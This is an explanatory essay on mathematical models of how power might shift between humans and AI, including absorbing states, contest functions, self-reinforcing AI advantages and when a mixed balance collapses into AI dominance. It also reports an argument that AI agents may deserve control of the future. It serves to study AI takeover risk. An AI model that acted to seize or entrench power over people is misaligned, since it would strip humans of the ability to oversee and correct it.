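# Absorbing states, attractors and irreversibility in models of how power is divided between humans and AI

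## What the models describe and the terms they use

Researchers who model the long-run division of power between humans and artificial intelligence borrow their method from physics and ecology. They describe the division with a few numbers, write a rule for how those numbers change, and work out where the rule leads. They want to know whether, if humans share power with far more capable AI systems, the division will stay the same, drift, or shift permanently to one side.

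The variable in these models is the human share of power, x, which is the fraction of effective control over collective outcomes that humans hold. It ranges from 0 to 1. In the case of a national budget, when x is near 0.9, AI systems draft the budget and forecast its effects, but the legislature can read the draft, reject it and have its own staff write another, and the money goes where the legislature voted. When x is near 0.1, the legislature still votes, but no human staff could write a replacement, and nobody in the ministries can redirect the software that runs them. If the legislature rejects a budget, it gets back a reworded version with the same spending.

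Using a single number to describe how power is divided between humans and AI is a simplification. Humans might keep control of the courts but lose control of the army, and an average wouldn't show this. A single number also groups all humans together, although a world in which a dozen people direct all the AI systems is very different from one in which everybody does.

A mixed state is any division of power in which humans and AI each hold a substantial share. AI dominance is a state in which humans have no effective control over collective outcomes, whether or not they live well.

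### Resting points and basins

A marble sits on a curved track that runs from x = 0 on the left to x = 1 on the right. The track has a pit at the far left, a hump at 0.3 and a dip at 0.6, then rises again towards the right-hand end. An equilibrium is a position where the marble stays if nothing disturbs it. The floor of the pit, the bottom of the dip and the exact top of the hump are all equilibria, though in practice the marble would not stay on the hump for long.

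An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which the system returns after small disturbances, such as the dip at 0.6. A marble pushed from 0.6 to 0.35 rolls back, but if it is pushed to 0.25 it rolls into the pit. The dip's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the marble ends in the dip. The top of the hump is the basin boundary, or separatrix, between that basin and the pit's.

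A state is absorbing if the system can never leave it after entering, because no disturbance in the model is enough to move it out. If disturbances do move the system out, but only very rarely, the state is near-absorbing.

A saddle point is an equilibrium that draws the system in along some directions and pushes it away along others, so it needs at least two dimensions. On a mountain pass, for example, a marble released on the ridge rolls down towards the pass, and a marble nudged towards either valley rolls away from it. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models two variables, human skill and the degree of delegation to AI. It has two attractors, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and full delegation, and a saddle lies between them. The starting points from which the system runs into the saddle form a curve, which the paper proves is the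 boundary between the two basins. No trajectory crosses this curve, so two starting points on either side of it lead to different attractors, even if they are very close together.

An equilibrium between two extremes can also be an attractor. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), this depends on whether the advantage of using AI grows or shrinks as more people adopt it. If it grows, an equilibrium with partial adoption is a saddle, and the population tips towards no adoption or full adoption. If it shrinks, the equilibrium with partial adoption is stable and coexistence lasts. The model concerns skill rather than power, but models of power need the same check, because a mixed equilibrium lasts only if it is stable under small disturbances.

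Modellers can also map basins by running a model from many starting points and recording where it settles. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) does this for a 35 × 35 grid of starting points that differ in how developed AI is and how strong governance is. The system settles into coexistence from 52.5% of them, AI domination from 40.5%, and a locked-in state with low benefits from 7.0%. These percentages are shares of the grid, and they would be probabilities only if every point were equally likely to be the real starting point. They also depend on the range the grid covers. Higher initial AI development leads to domination, so a grid that extended further in that direction would presumably have produced a higher domination figure. "Domination" here may also be weaker than AI dominance in the strict sense, where humans have no control at all, because the model's own domination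 index averages 0.440 in that basin.

### A chain of three states

A marble on a slope is a suitable model for a system that changes smoothly, but a Markov chain is simpler for arrangements that last for years and then change abruptly. It lists the possible states and, for each one, the chance of moving to every other state in the next step. In the table below, each step is one year. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

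| State this year | Human control next year | Mixed next year | AI dominance next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| AI dominance | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The hazard rate of an arrangement is the chance per unit of time that it ends, given that it has lasted so far. For the mixed state, this is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 a year. The mixed state therefore lasts ten years on average and has about a 12% chance of lasting twenty (0.9^20).

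A ratchet is a process whose steps are easier to take than to undo. In the model, the step from human control to the mixed state is only a slight ratchet, with a 10% chance each year of entering the mixed state and an 8% chance of returning. The step from the mixed state to AI dominance has a 2% chance each year and is a complete ratchet, because the chance of leaving AI dominance is zero.

When the chain leaves the mixed state, it is four times as likely to return to human control as to move to AI dominance. It still eventually ends in AI dominance with certainty, because the bottom row has no exit. T(H) is the average wait for AI dominance starting from human control, and T(M) is the average wait starting from the mixed state. Human control lasts ten years on average before the chain moves to the mixed state, so T(H) = 10 + T(M). After one year in the mixed state, the chain has an 8% chance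 of being in human control and a 90% chance of still being in the mixed state, so T(M) = 1 + 0.08 T(H) + 0.90 T(M). The solution is T(M) = 90 years and T(H) = 100 years. Starting from human control, the chance of AI dominance within the first 50 years is about 38%.

Path dependence means that the final outcome depends on the starting point or on the order of events. This chain has none, because every start leads to AI dominance and only the date differs. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (Bramson, 2008), which defines such terms for Markov chains, likewise treats a system with only one possible end as path-independent. The starting point matters a great deal if the top row is changed so that human control is absorbing too. The chance of ending in AI dominance is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08), or 20%, from the mixed state and zero from human control.

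### Attracting, trapping and costly to leave

People who call AI dominance a final state may mean that the system tends towards it, that the system cannot leave it, or that leaving it would be very difficult. These claims are independent, but people often treat an argument for one as an argument for the others.

In the original table, attraction and trapping are separate properties. Human control attracts the chain, since after a slip into the mixed state the next move is back to human control four times out of five. It does not trap the chain, which slips out again one year in ten. AI dominance traps the chain completely but exerts little pull on it. Similarly, the pit at the far left has no effect on a marble resting at 0.6, however steep the pit's walls are.

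Some of the confusion comes from different uses of the word "attractor". Bramson uses it only for a state or closed set of states that the system never leaves, and uses "basin" for the states from which the system is certain to arrive there. By those definitions, AI dominance is the only attractor in the table, and human control lies in its basin. By the looser definition used for the marble, human control is the attractor. Bramson's attractor is where the chain ends up given unlimited time, while the looser term refers to where it tends to go next, which may be more useful to know for somebody living in the first few decades.

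Suppose next that AI dominance has a small exit, with a chance of 0.001 a year of moving back to the mixed state. A spell of AI dominance then lasts 1,000 years on average, and over a very long run the chain spends about 92% of its time there, which makes AI dominance a near-absorbing state. Bramson's criticality measures how far a move closes off future states. It is one minus the ratio of the number of states the system can reach after the move to the number it could reach before. With no exit, the move from mixed to AI dominance cuts the reachable states from three to one, so its criticality is 2/3. With the small exit, all three states remain reachable and the criticality is zero. Criticality is the same whether the exit opens once in a thousand years or every other year, so saying that humans could recover control is of little use without a timescale.

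A claim that AI dominance is irreversible also needs to account for the losses that reversing it would cause, which a transition table does not record. Suppose humans could regain control only by shutting down the systems that run farms, ports and power stations. They would have a return path, meaning a sequence of actions open to humans that would restore a substantial human share of power, but taking it would cause famine. Bramson sketches how a modeller might compare routes in an ordinary policy problem: assign a cost to each change, add up the costs along each route, and look for the feasible route with the lowest total. Someone who calls AI dominance irreversible may mean that no return path exists, or that even the least harmful one would cause greater losses than anyone would accept. A single workable path refutes the first claim. The second is harder to assess because it depends on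 estimates of the losses and on who would bear them.

All these calculations assume that the table stays fixed. Bramson shows that the set of reachable states never grows as a system moves from state to state, as long as the transitions don't change. A new technology or a conflict among the AI systems could open an exit that the table lacks, or close one that it includes.

### Where the question came from

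The idea of a final political arrangement is older than these models. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine would all count. Bostrom thought that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" once formed, if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges from arising.

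Bostrom considers a bad singleton dangerous largely because it faces none of the outside pressures that can change or end a bad government. A badly run country can fall behind its competitors, suffer invasion, lose people to emigration, or pick up ideas from neighbours that do better. A singleton has no competitors or neighbours. Yet an absorbing state is harmful only if the state itself is bad, and Bostrom also saw the singleton as a possible remedy. *The Future of Human Evolution* argues that if undirected competition leads somewhere terrible by default, humanity can avoid that outcome only by taking control of its own evolution, which would require a singleton.

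Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage", a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this level depends on circumstances, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also suggests that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. In the three-state chain, an AI system with a large enough advantage to take control could move the chain from the mixed state to AI dominance, but the chain could still move back if the system were not safe from later attack.

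People disagreed from the start about how likely such an advantage is. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online reading-group discussion of the idea, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that very fast changes in capability could produce such an advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. He said a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90% if the value of different resources shifted abruptly. He thought this was not too likely, and he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless change was rapid. His argument covers a sudden capture of power by one project, but not gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose their share slowly without anyone seizing it.

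The question took its present form at a workshop on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria" on 14 July 2025. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people at most kinds of intellectual work.) David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised the workshop, according to Schaeffer (2025), *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. In their announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they asked "which positive equilibria are stable, if any", and whether future civilisations have several basins of attraction that differ in kind.

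The talks did not agree on an answer, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes one direct disagreement. Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell responded with an evolutionary game theory model in which an equilibrium that preserves welfare can emerge, for example when only two states compete. How well this answers MacInnes depends largely on whether the result still holds when a third state competes.

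Duvenaud, one of the organisers, wrote in *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He did not think it obvious that humanity was doomed, but the best plan still seemed to him to be asking AI what to do and hoping that property rights hold. He also wished the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. This is one person's judgement of a single day on which most talks ran under ten minutes, so it is better evidence of how young the field is than of whether a good stable state exists. The question of what good stable states people might hope to reach was still open in the call for a third workshop, in Berkeley in May 2026, *Upcoming workshop on post-AGI civilizational equilibria*.

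### Control and welfare

AI dominance refers to who controls outcomes, and human welfare could be high or low under it. People might be rich, healthy and safe in a world whose direction they cannot influence. They might also be miserable with x equal to 1, as most people were for most of history. Bostrom similarly wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

Some writers would not mind the shift if it came peacefully. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has argued that AI agents may deserve control over the future just as human children do. He agrees with the pessimists that human disempowerment is probably inevitable, even under strict regulation, but disagrees about whether it would be a loss. He compares humans today with eighteenth-century aristocrats, many of whom gained personally from the industrial changes that ended their class's dominance. Stuart Russell,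 a computer scientist at Berkeley, takes the opposite side in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*. He told his audience that most of them thought human control essential and rejected the view that the planet would be better off with AI systems in place of people.

Irreversibility still matters to someone who cares only about welfare. If AI dominance is an absorbing state, people who live well under it have no way to correct a later decline in their welfare.

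## Writing a simple model: when a shared balance of power is stable

In the three-state chain, the modeller has to pick the yearly chances by hand. A contest model instead derives the movement of x from what each side owns and how strongly ownership helps it to win more. The simplest version has one rule and two parameters. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrations, not estimates.

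Suppose that humans and AI systems each hold some resources, such as money, computing power, land and weapons, and that a side's share of resources is also its share of power. In each period both sides use everything they have to compete for the next period's resources. The rule is easiest to write in odds, which are the human share divided by the AI share. A human share of 60% gives odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The rule is:

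new odds = a × (old odds)^m

The factor a measures humans' efficiency relative to AI's. If AI wins 1.05 units for every unit that humans win when the two sides have equal resources, a is 1/1.05. The exponent m measures decisiveness, which is how strongly a small advantage in resources raises the stronger side's share of what both are competing for. Suppose a is 1 and humans hold twice as much as AI. With m = 1, humans win twice as much as AI in the next period. With m = 0.8 they win 1.74 times as much, so their lead shrinks, and with m = 1.2 they win 2.30 times as much, so it grows.

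### Where the rule comes from

Economists call the formula behind this rule a contest success function. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, trace its usual form to Gordon Tullock's 1980 work on rent-seeking, which is spending to capture wealth that already exists. Jack Hirshleifer analysed such functions in 1989 as "technologies of conflict". In 1996 Stergios Skaperdas derived the wider family from axioms. A key axiom is that the result between two parties depends only on the weapons those two hold. If G₁ and G₂ are the two sides' weapons and φ is the first side's advantage, the first side's chance of winning is φG₁^m / (φG₁^m + (1 − φ)G₂^m). Dividing this by the other side's chance gives the rule above, with a = φ/(1 − φ). If humans are the first side, an AI edge of 5% corresponds to φ = 0.488.

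The function originally gives the chance of winning a single conflict, but in this model it gives a share of power. Caruso, in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, also interprets it as a share when the parties are indifferent to risk. The choice matters when the contest repeats, because if each contest were winner-takes-all, a result of 44% would mean a 44% chance that humans get everything, and no mixed state would survive the first period.

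*Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) applies the same function to lobbying and lawsuits, where each side spends money on evidence and arguments to persuade a politician or a judge. This is probably closer than armed conflict to how humans and AI systems would compete for influence in peacetime.

### Finding the resting point

Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns the rule into a straight line. The log-odds, L, is zero when the two sides are equal, about −2.2 when the human share is 10%, and about −4.6 when it is 1%. The rule becomes:

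L(next) = m L + ln a

At a resting point L(next) equals L, so L* = ln a / (1 − m). Subtracting L* from both sides of the equation for L(next) shows that the distance from the resting point is multiplied by m each period. If m is below 1, the distance shrinks and the resting point is an attractor. If m is above 1, the distance grows and the resting point is unstable, like the hump on the marble's track.

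Suppose AI is 5% more efficient, so that ln a is −0.0488. With m = 0.8, L* is −0.244, which is a human share of about 44%. The system moves toward L* from any mixed starting point, closing a fifth of the remaining distance each period. With m = 1.2, L* is +0.244, a human share of about 56%, but the system moves away from it. The table shows how the human share changes from two starting points, one below 56% and one above.

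| Decisiveness m | Start | After 5 periods | After 10 | After 20 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 55% | 48% | 45% | 44% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 49% | 46% | 44% | 44% |
| 1 | 55% | 49% | 43% | 32% | towards 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 54% | 48% | 36% | towards 0 |
| 1.2 | 55% | 53% | 49% | 20% | towards 0 |
| 1.2 | 60% | 66% | 78% | 99.8% | towards 100% |

An observer could easily misread the first ten periods. Starting from 55%, humans still hold 49% after ten periods when m is 1.2 and only 45% when m is 0.8, but they eventually lose nearly everything in the first case, while their share levels off in the second. The size of each period's loss is more informative than the share itself, because losses shrink over time on the stable path and grow on the other.

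With m = 1 and any AI edge, the model has no resting point where humans and AI both hold power. The human odds fall by the same proportion every period. Starting from 50%, the human share reaches 10% after about 45 periods and 1% after about 94. It never reaches zero, so in this model the system keeps approaching strict AI dominance without reaching it. Whether humans could still recover from a 1% share is a separate question about return paths.

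### What a stable resting point leaves open

A resting point can be stable and still leave humans with almost no power. The formula for L* divides the AI edge by 1 − m, so a small edge has a large effect when m is close to 1. With the same 5% edge, the human share settles at 44% for m = 0.8, at 27% for m = 0.95 and at 0.8% for m = 0.99. A larger edge can make the human share very small even at lower decisiveness. If AI is twice as efficient and m is 0.8, the share settles at 3%. These figures assume a constant edge. If the edge grew over time, the resting point would fall.

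The model also assumes that all resources are contested in every period, which is rarely true outside total war. Suppose instead that only a tenth are contested each period and each side keeps its share of the rest. The resting points stay the same, and the border between stable and unstable is still m = 1, but the shares change a tenth as fast. Constitutions, property law and strong defences may work like this, in which case they slow a shift in power without changing its direction.

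So the result depends on whether m is above or below 1, and research on conflict gives little help with that. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2006 that they knew of no empirical estimates of these functions. Modellers usually take m to be at most 1, but Skaperdas and Vaidya explain that they do so to ensure a Nash equilibrium in which neither side randomises. They choose it for mathematical convenience, so it is not evidence that real contests are indecisive. Most of *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* uses m = 1 and equal efficiency for simplicity. That is harmless in a single contest, but in a repeated one it is the exact border between the two cases, where any division of power would persist unchanged and the slightest AI advantage would start a permanent shift towards AI.

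One interpretation of m makes its value easier to guess. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report a derivation by Hao Jia in which m measures how little luck affects the outcome. When luck matters a lot, m is low and the weaker side wins fairly often. If AI systems can plan better and make fewer mistakes, they might reduce the role of luck, which would raise m as well as lowering a. This is speculative, but it would mean that a modeller can't safely treat the two parameters as independent.

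### Hirshleifer's two conditions

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when rivals can coexist with nobody above them to enforce rules. He called this anarchy and argued that it is a spontaneous order, not chaos. A later printing as a book chapter (Hirshleifer, Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2009) gives as examples the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago, gold miners facing claim jumpers, and male elephant seals fighting over females. Each contestant divides its effort between using the resources it holds and fighting to keep them or take more.

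Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if returns to fighting diminish strongly (that is, decisiveness is low enough) and each contestant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

The contest model above can show how these conditions interact if each side also chooses what fraction of its resources to spend on fighting. Suppose total resources are 100 and the two sides are equally efficient. Each side picks the fraction that maximises its own long-run output, taking the other's choice as given. For m below 1, both sides then spend m / (2 − m) of their resources on fighting. With m = 0.5, each spends a third and produces 33. With m = 0.8, each spends two thirds and produces 17. With m = 0.9, each spends 82% and produces 9. If a side needs to produce 20 to survive, coexistence fails once m passes 0.75, even though the division of resources would be stable up to 1. More decisive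 contests therefore threaten a mixed state both by making leads grow and by reducing what both sides produce.

The survival condition probably constrains humans more than AI. People need food every day. An AI system stops working without electricity, but somebody can restart it later from a stored copy.

According to Hirshleifer, when either condition fails, anarchy may give way to a more organised system such as a hierarchy, or dissolve into what he called "amorphy". Under amorphy, nobody holds resources for long, and everyone consumes what they find on the move, as fish do in the open sea. A model in which two shares add up to 1 can represent hierarchy, with x near 0 or 1, but not amorphy. For humans and AI, amorphy would mean that no person or system keeps control of anything long enough to direct it.

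*The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) concludes that success makes further success more likely, so one side is likely to dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is relatively low. *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2011) reaches a similar result for societies that evolve through conflict, provided that outsiders have little influence. An outside power can presumably support the weaker side, but a contest between all humans and all AI systems has no outsider to do so.

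### The test for a mixed state

The results so far are cases of a more general rule that also applies to models without a contest function. A mixed state is stable only if a side that loses some of its share of power gains a relative advantage from the loss.

In the example with m = 0.8, humans at 44% win exactly enough each period to stay at 44%. If a shock knocks them down to 40%, they then win slightly more than in proportion to what they have left, and climb to 40.8%. With m = 1.2, if a shock takes them from 56% to 52%, they win less than proportionally and slip to 51.2%. Winning more than proportionally after a loss is necessary for stability but not sufficient, because if the correction is more than twice as large as the loss, the share overshoots and swings more widely each time.

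Hirshleifer's earlier work contains an example of such an advantage, which he called the paradox of power. In the version that Caruso sets out, each side divides its resources between weapons and production, all output goes into a common pool, and the sides split the pool in proportion to their weapons (so m is 1). Suppose AI has 60 units and humans have 40. Each side does best by spending 25 on weapons. They then produce 35 and 15, and each takes half of the pool, or 25. The poorer side ends up with as much as the richer side because it gives up less by fighting and gains a claim on the richer side's output. The outcome stays equal until one side has more than three times the resources of the other. At 80 against 20, humans put everything into weapons and still end up with about 24.7 against 30.6.

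The range depends on decisiveness, m. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, writes out the equations for a general m. Solving them for simple additive production gives a limit of (2 + m)/m, which is a ratio of 5 when m is 0.5 and 2 when m is 2.

The paradox of power is weaker evidence for a lasting mixed state than it seems, because the two sides compete only for output. AI can't take the 40 units that humans start with, whatever the outcome of the contest. If the two sides fight over the resources themselves, as in the repeated model, a side that loses in one period has less to fight with in the next. Anyone who uses the paradox to argue that humans will maintain their position against AI has to identify which human resources AI can't take.

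A balancing force can also work for small gaps in power and fail for large ones. In *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025), players build up power at increasing cost, and their success in conflicts depends on how far ahead they are. Closely matched rivals push each other to keep building, so neither pulls away, but a player who falls far behind has less reason to keep trying. Equality can therefore be stable within a corridor of small differences, while outside it one side takes over. The idea of the corridor comes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's two-player model of a state and its citizens.

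Papazyan's main result is that the corridor narrows and eventually disappears as the number of players grows, leaving only strong dictatorships and sufficiently concentrated oligarchies stable. The paper is about human societies, but it raises the same doubt as Liam Patell's workshop model of two competing states. If many separate AI systems and human groups compete, a two-player model may make a balance look safer than it is.

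### What could do the balancing between humans and AI

Some researchers have looked for balancing forces in evolutionary game theory. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, apply the hawk-dove game to humans and AI. Hawks fight over a resource and doves give way. When hawks are common they keep injuring each other, so doves do better, and the population settles at a mixture. If the resource is worth 4 points and losing a fight takes away 10, 40% play hawk. This mixture passes the stability test, but it is a balance between aggressive and peaceful behaviour, and we can infer little from it about how much power humans have. It also depends on fights being harmful. If losing takes away 4 points or fewer, everyone plays hawk, and losing may do little harm to an AI system that has backup copies.

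A more direct candidate is complementary skill. If humans and AI are good at different things, each becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. Heley's equations include a number s for how well the two sides' work combines. With s = 2, output is the square of (√human work + √AI work). If AI does 90 units of work and humans do 10, output is 160, where simple addition would give 100. One more unit of human work adds about 4 to output, and one more unit of AI work adds about 1.33, so humans gain a relative advantage from being the smaller side. This advantage disappears when AI can do the human part of the work, because s is then 1 and a unit of work adds the same whoever does it.

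Even while the skills remain complementary, a party can be useful without having power. Skaperdas and Vaidya show that in the presence of conflict a party can easily be paid less the more productive it is. Caruso describes a related result from Skaperdas, in which only one side arms itself and the stronger side produces less per unit of effort. That side gives up less output by fighting, so it fights more. A human workforce that AI systems badly need may just keep working, and its usefulness would give it power only if people could credibly refuse to work.

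Another possibility is that control becomes harder to maintain as it expands. The more an AI system controls, the more it has to monitor and defend, and the more reason people have to resist. In Herschel Grossman's model of insurrection, which Caruso also summarises, a ruler taxes peasant families and hires soldiers, and the families divide their time between farming, soldiering and revolt. A higher tax rate shrinks the ruler's tax base and makes a successful revolt more likely, so even the threat of revolt keeps taxes down.

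Both restraints depend on the ruler needing people. If AI does the farming, a revolt no longer deprives the ruler of income, and if AI does the soldiering, the ruler doesn't have to pay anybody who might change sides. Rebels could still do a lot of damage if the systems AI depends on are easy to sabotage. This balancing force seems to weaken more than the others considered here when AI can do the work, because most of the cost of control in human history has been the cost of human staff.

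Scarce human approval is a more durable source of human power. Suppose the law requires a person's signature on every large loan, and AI-run firms apply for ten times as many loans as before. Each signature becomes more valuable, even though the people signing may be no better than AI at judging loans. This advantage comes from the rule, so people keep it even when AI can do the work, but they lose it if nobody enforces the rule or if AI systems enforce it and then stop.

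AI systems can also try to win approval by persuasion. Skaperdas and Vaidya model persuasion with a version of the contest function in which the judge's initial leaning multiplies the odds. If judges start out 60% inclined towards the human side, this multiplies the human odds by 1.5 each period, and with m = 0.8 and the usual AI edge the human share settles at 86%. If they are only 40% inclined, it settles at 9%. A fixed leaning moves the resting point but doesn't change whether it is stable. With m = 1.2 the resting point is still unstable, but a 60% leaning moves it from a human share of 56% down to 14%, so humans would win from a much weaker position. Approval could make a mixed state stable only if it became worth more as the human share fell and the people giving it kept judging for themselves.

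## Checking whether an AI advantage feeds on itself

In the contest model above, AI has a fixed efficiency advantage. If AI systems can use what they win to become more efficient, that advantage grows, and a balance that looked stable may move or disappear. The worked examples below are again illustrations, not estimates.

### Increasing returns

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of two technologies competing for buyers. Half the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose buyers give up their own preference once the other technology leads by ten adopters. At first everyone buys the technology they prefer, so the lead changes like a running count of heads minus tails in a series of coin flips. Once either technology leads by ten, every later buyer chooses it.

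On average this takes 100 buyers, and the winner isn't necessarily the better technology. Each technology starts with a 50% chance of winning, but if the first five buyers all happen to prefer A, its chance rises to 75%.

Arthur also worked with urn models, which show more clearly when an early lead becomes permanent. An urn holds one red ball and one white ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats the process many times. The first draw moves the red share from a half to either two thirds or one third, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share therefore settles, but it is equally likely to settle at any value, and luck in the first few draws largely decides which.

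This urn ends with a lasting mixture because the chance of adding a red ball is proportional to the number of red balls already there. An early AI lead could likewise become permanent without growing into dominance. The outcome is different if the odds of adding a red ball are the red-to-white ratio raised to a power m other than 1, as the contest model allows. With m above 1, one colour takes over almost completely, and which one depends on early luck. With m below 1, the urn returns to an even mixture whatever happened early on.

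### When the larger side grows faster

In the contest model, any share one side gains, the other loses. But economies can also grow, so a side can get richer while falling behind. A simple growth rule is dY/dt = Y^p, where Y is output and p measures how strongly output feeds its own growth. If p is 1, both sides grow at the same percentage rate and the ratio between them stays constant. If p is below 1, the smaller side catches up. If p is above 1, the larger side grows faster in percentage terms and the ratio widens.

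With p = 2, an economy that starts at Y₀ has output Y₀ / (1 − Y₀t) at time t. The table shows output over time for two economies, one starting at 2 and the other at 1.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 14% |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 2% |

The follower nearly doubles its output while its share falls from a third to a fiftieth. The equation gives the leader infinite output at t = 0.5, which is impossible, so growth must slow before then. The final gap between the two depends on when growth slows, which the equation does not determine.

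### Could a leader outgrow everyone else?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies the same equation to countries. He leaves military force aside and asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing. After AGI, an economy could invest its output in more AI workers and robots, whose output would pay for still more of them, so its growth rate might keep rising as it got bigger. Taken at face value, what Davidson calls the superexponential growth argument means the largest economy eventually produces almost all of the world's output. He notes, however, that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

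Trade complicates this argument because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. In the example above, three followers of size 1 that pool their output start at 3 and outgrow the leader, which starts at 2. By t = 0.3, they produce 30 and the leader produces 5. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined. The United States has about 25%. Davidson points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. This comparison works only if the eightfold rise applies to the odds, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the US a 73% share. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

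Every country depends on imports, especially for advanced chips, so a leader that stopped trading would lose output at first. Davidson thinks it might accept the loss. If every economy shrank to a third of its size, the leader's would still be the largest, and with output doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover.

He finds it harder to answer the objection that technology spreads. Followers can copy what the leader has to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build, even though it revealed little more than a performance graph. A government that wanted to stop the spread would have to block its own companies from profitable sales abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the US, so the new machines would probably be built there too.

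Davidson's other argument concerns unclaimed resources, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries claimed the rest in proportion to their output, nobody's share would change, but a temporary lead could become permanent. A country with 90% of world output would lose its lead when it reached the limits of technology and others caught up, but if it had claimed 90% of the solar system by then, it would keep that share. Davidson leaves open how far the first to arrive can exclude the others, and therefore whether a country with 60% of output could claim nearly everything.

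He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a coalition extending today's export controls on chips, or a small group that had seized power, would be most likely to try.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario of very fast AI progress, thought Davidson overestimated the spread of technology. He argued that people copy products at human speed, so if the leader's research runs a hundred times faster than normal, its products will be obsolete before anyone has taken them apart. Spying would also become harder once no human knew the secrets. Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying a product at least as much as inventing one. The disagreement then narrowed to how good the followers' AI would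 be. Davidson accepted that copying might well be too slow if their AI was six months out of date. But he expected AI progress to level off eventually, and if factories and robots took many more years to multiply, the followers would have time to catch up. He also thought companies such as ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, could demand a large share of the gains.

Much of this applies to humans and AI, but copying may not slow an AI advantage as it slows a country's lead. A country that falls behind can buy or copy its rival's machines and run them itself, whereas people can't copy an AI system's abilities into their own heads. They can share in its progress only by owning or directing AI, so the spread of technology protects human power only as long as people can direct the technology that reaches them.

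### How a stable balance can slide

A stable mixed state can still shift as AI improves. In the contest model with m = 0.8, the stable human share is about 44% when AI's efficiency advantage is 1.05, 12% when it is 1.5 and 3% when it is 2. The human share still recovers after a shock, but to a lower level when AI's advantage is larger.

The current human share also makes the situation look better than it is. If AI's advantage rises by 5% each period, the human share trails its resting point by five periods once the early movements have died away. When the advantage reaches 1.5, humans still hold 31%, but the resting point has already fallen to 12%. If AI progress stopped then, the human share would keep falling for several periods. It would rise again if the advantage shrank, because nothing in this version of the model makes the decline irreversible.

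In these examples, AI's advantage grows for reasons outside the contest, but it could also grow because AI already holds more power. Suppose the advantage is 1.05 times the AI-to-human odds raised to the power b, so that it equals 1.05 when power is equally divided. The new odds are then proportional to the old odds raised to the power m + b, so the feedback b adds directly to the decisiveness m. With m = 0.8 and b = 0.1, the sum is 0.9 and the human share still settles, at 38%. With b = 0.3, each doubling of AI's odds raises its advantage by about 23%, the sum is 1.1, and no mixed state is stable.

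The effect of a growing AI advantage therefore depends on its source. An advantage that comes from outside lowers the level at which a stable balance settles, while one that comes from AI's own share of power removes the stable balance if m + b exceeds 1. A modeller who observes only that AI is improving can't tell which is happening.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

The feedback parameter b is specific to this illustration and has no measured value. The closest evidence is on whether AI speeds up AI research. Researchers already use AI to build better AI, so a feedback loop exists, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the existence of a loop doesn't determine its growth law. Slow experiments, diminishing returns, or shortages of computing power, energy or data might limit it.

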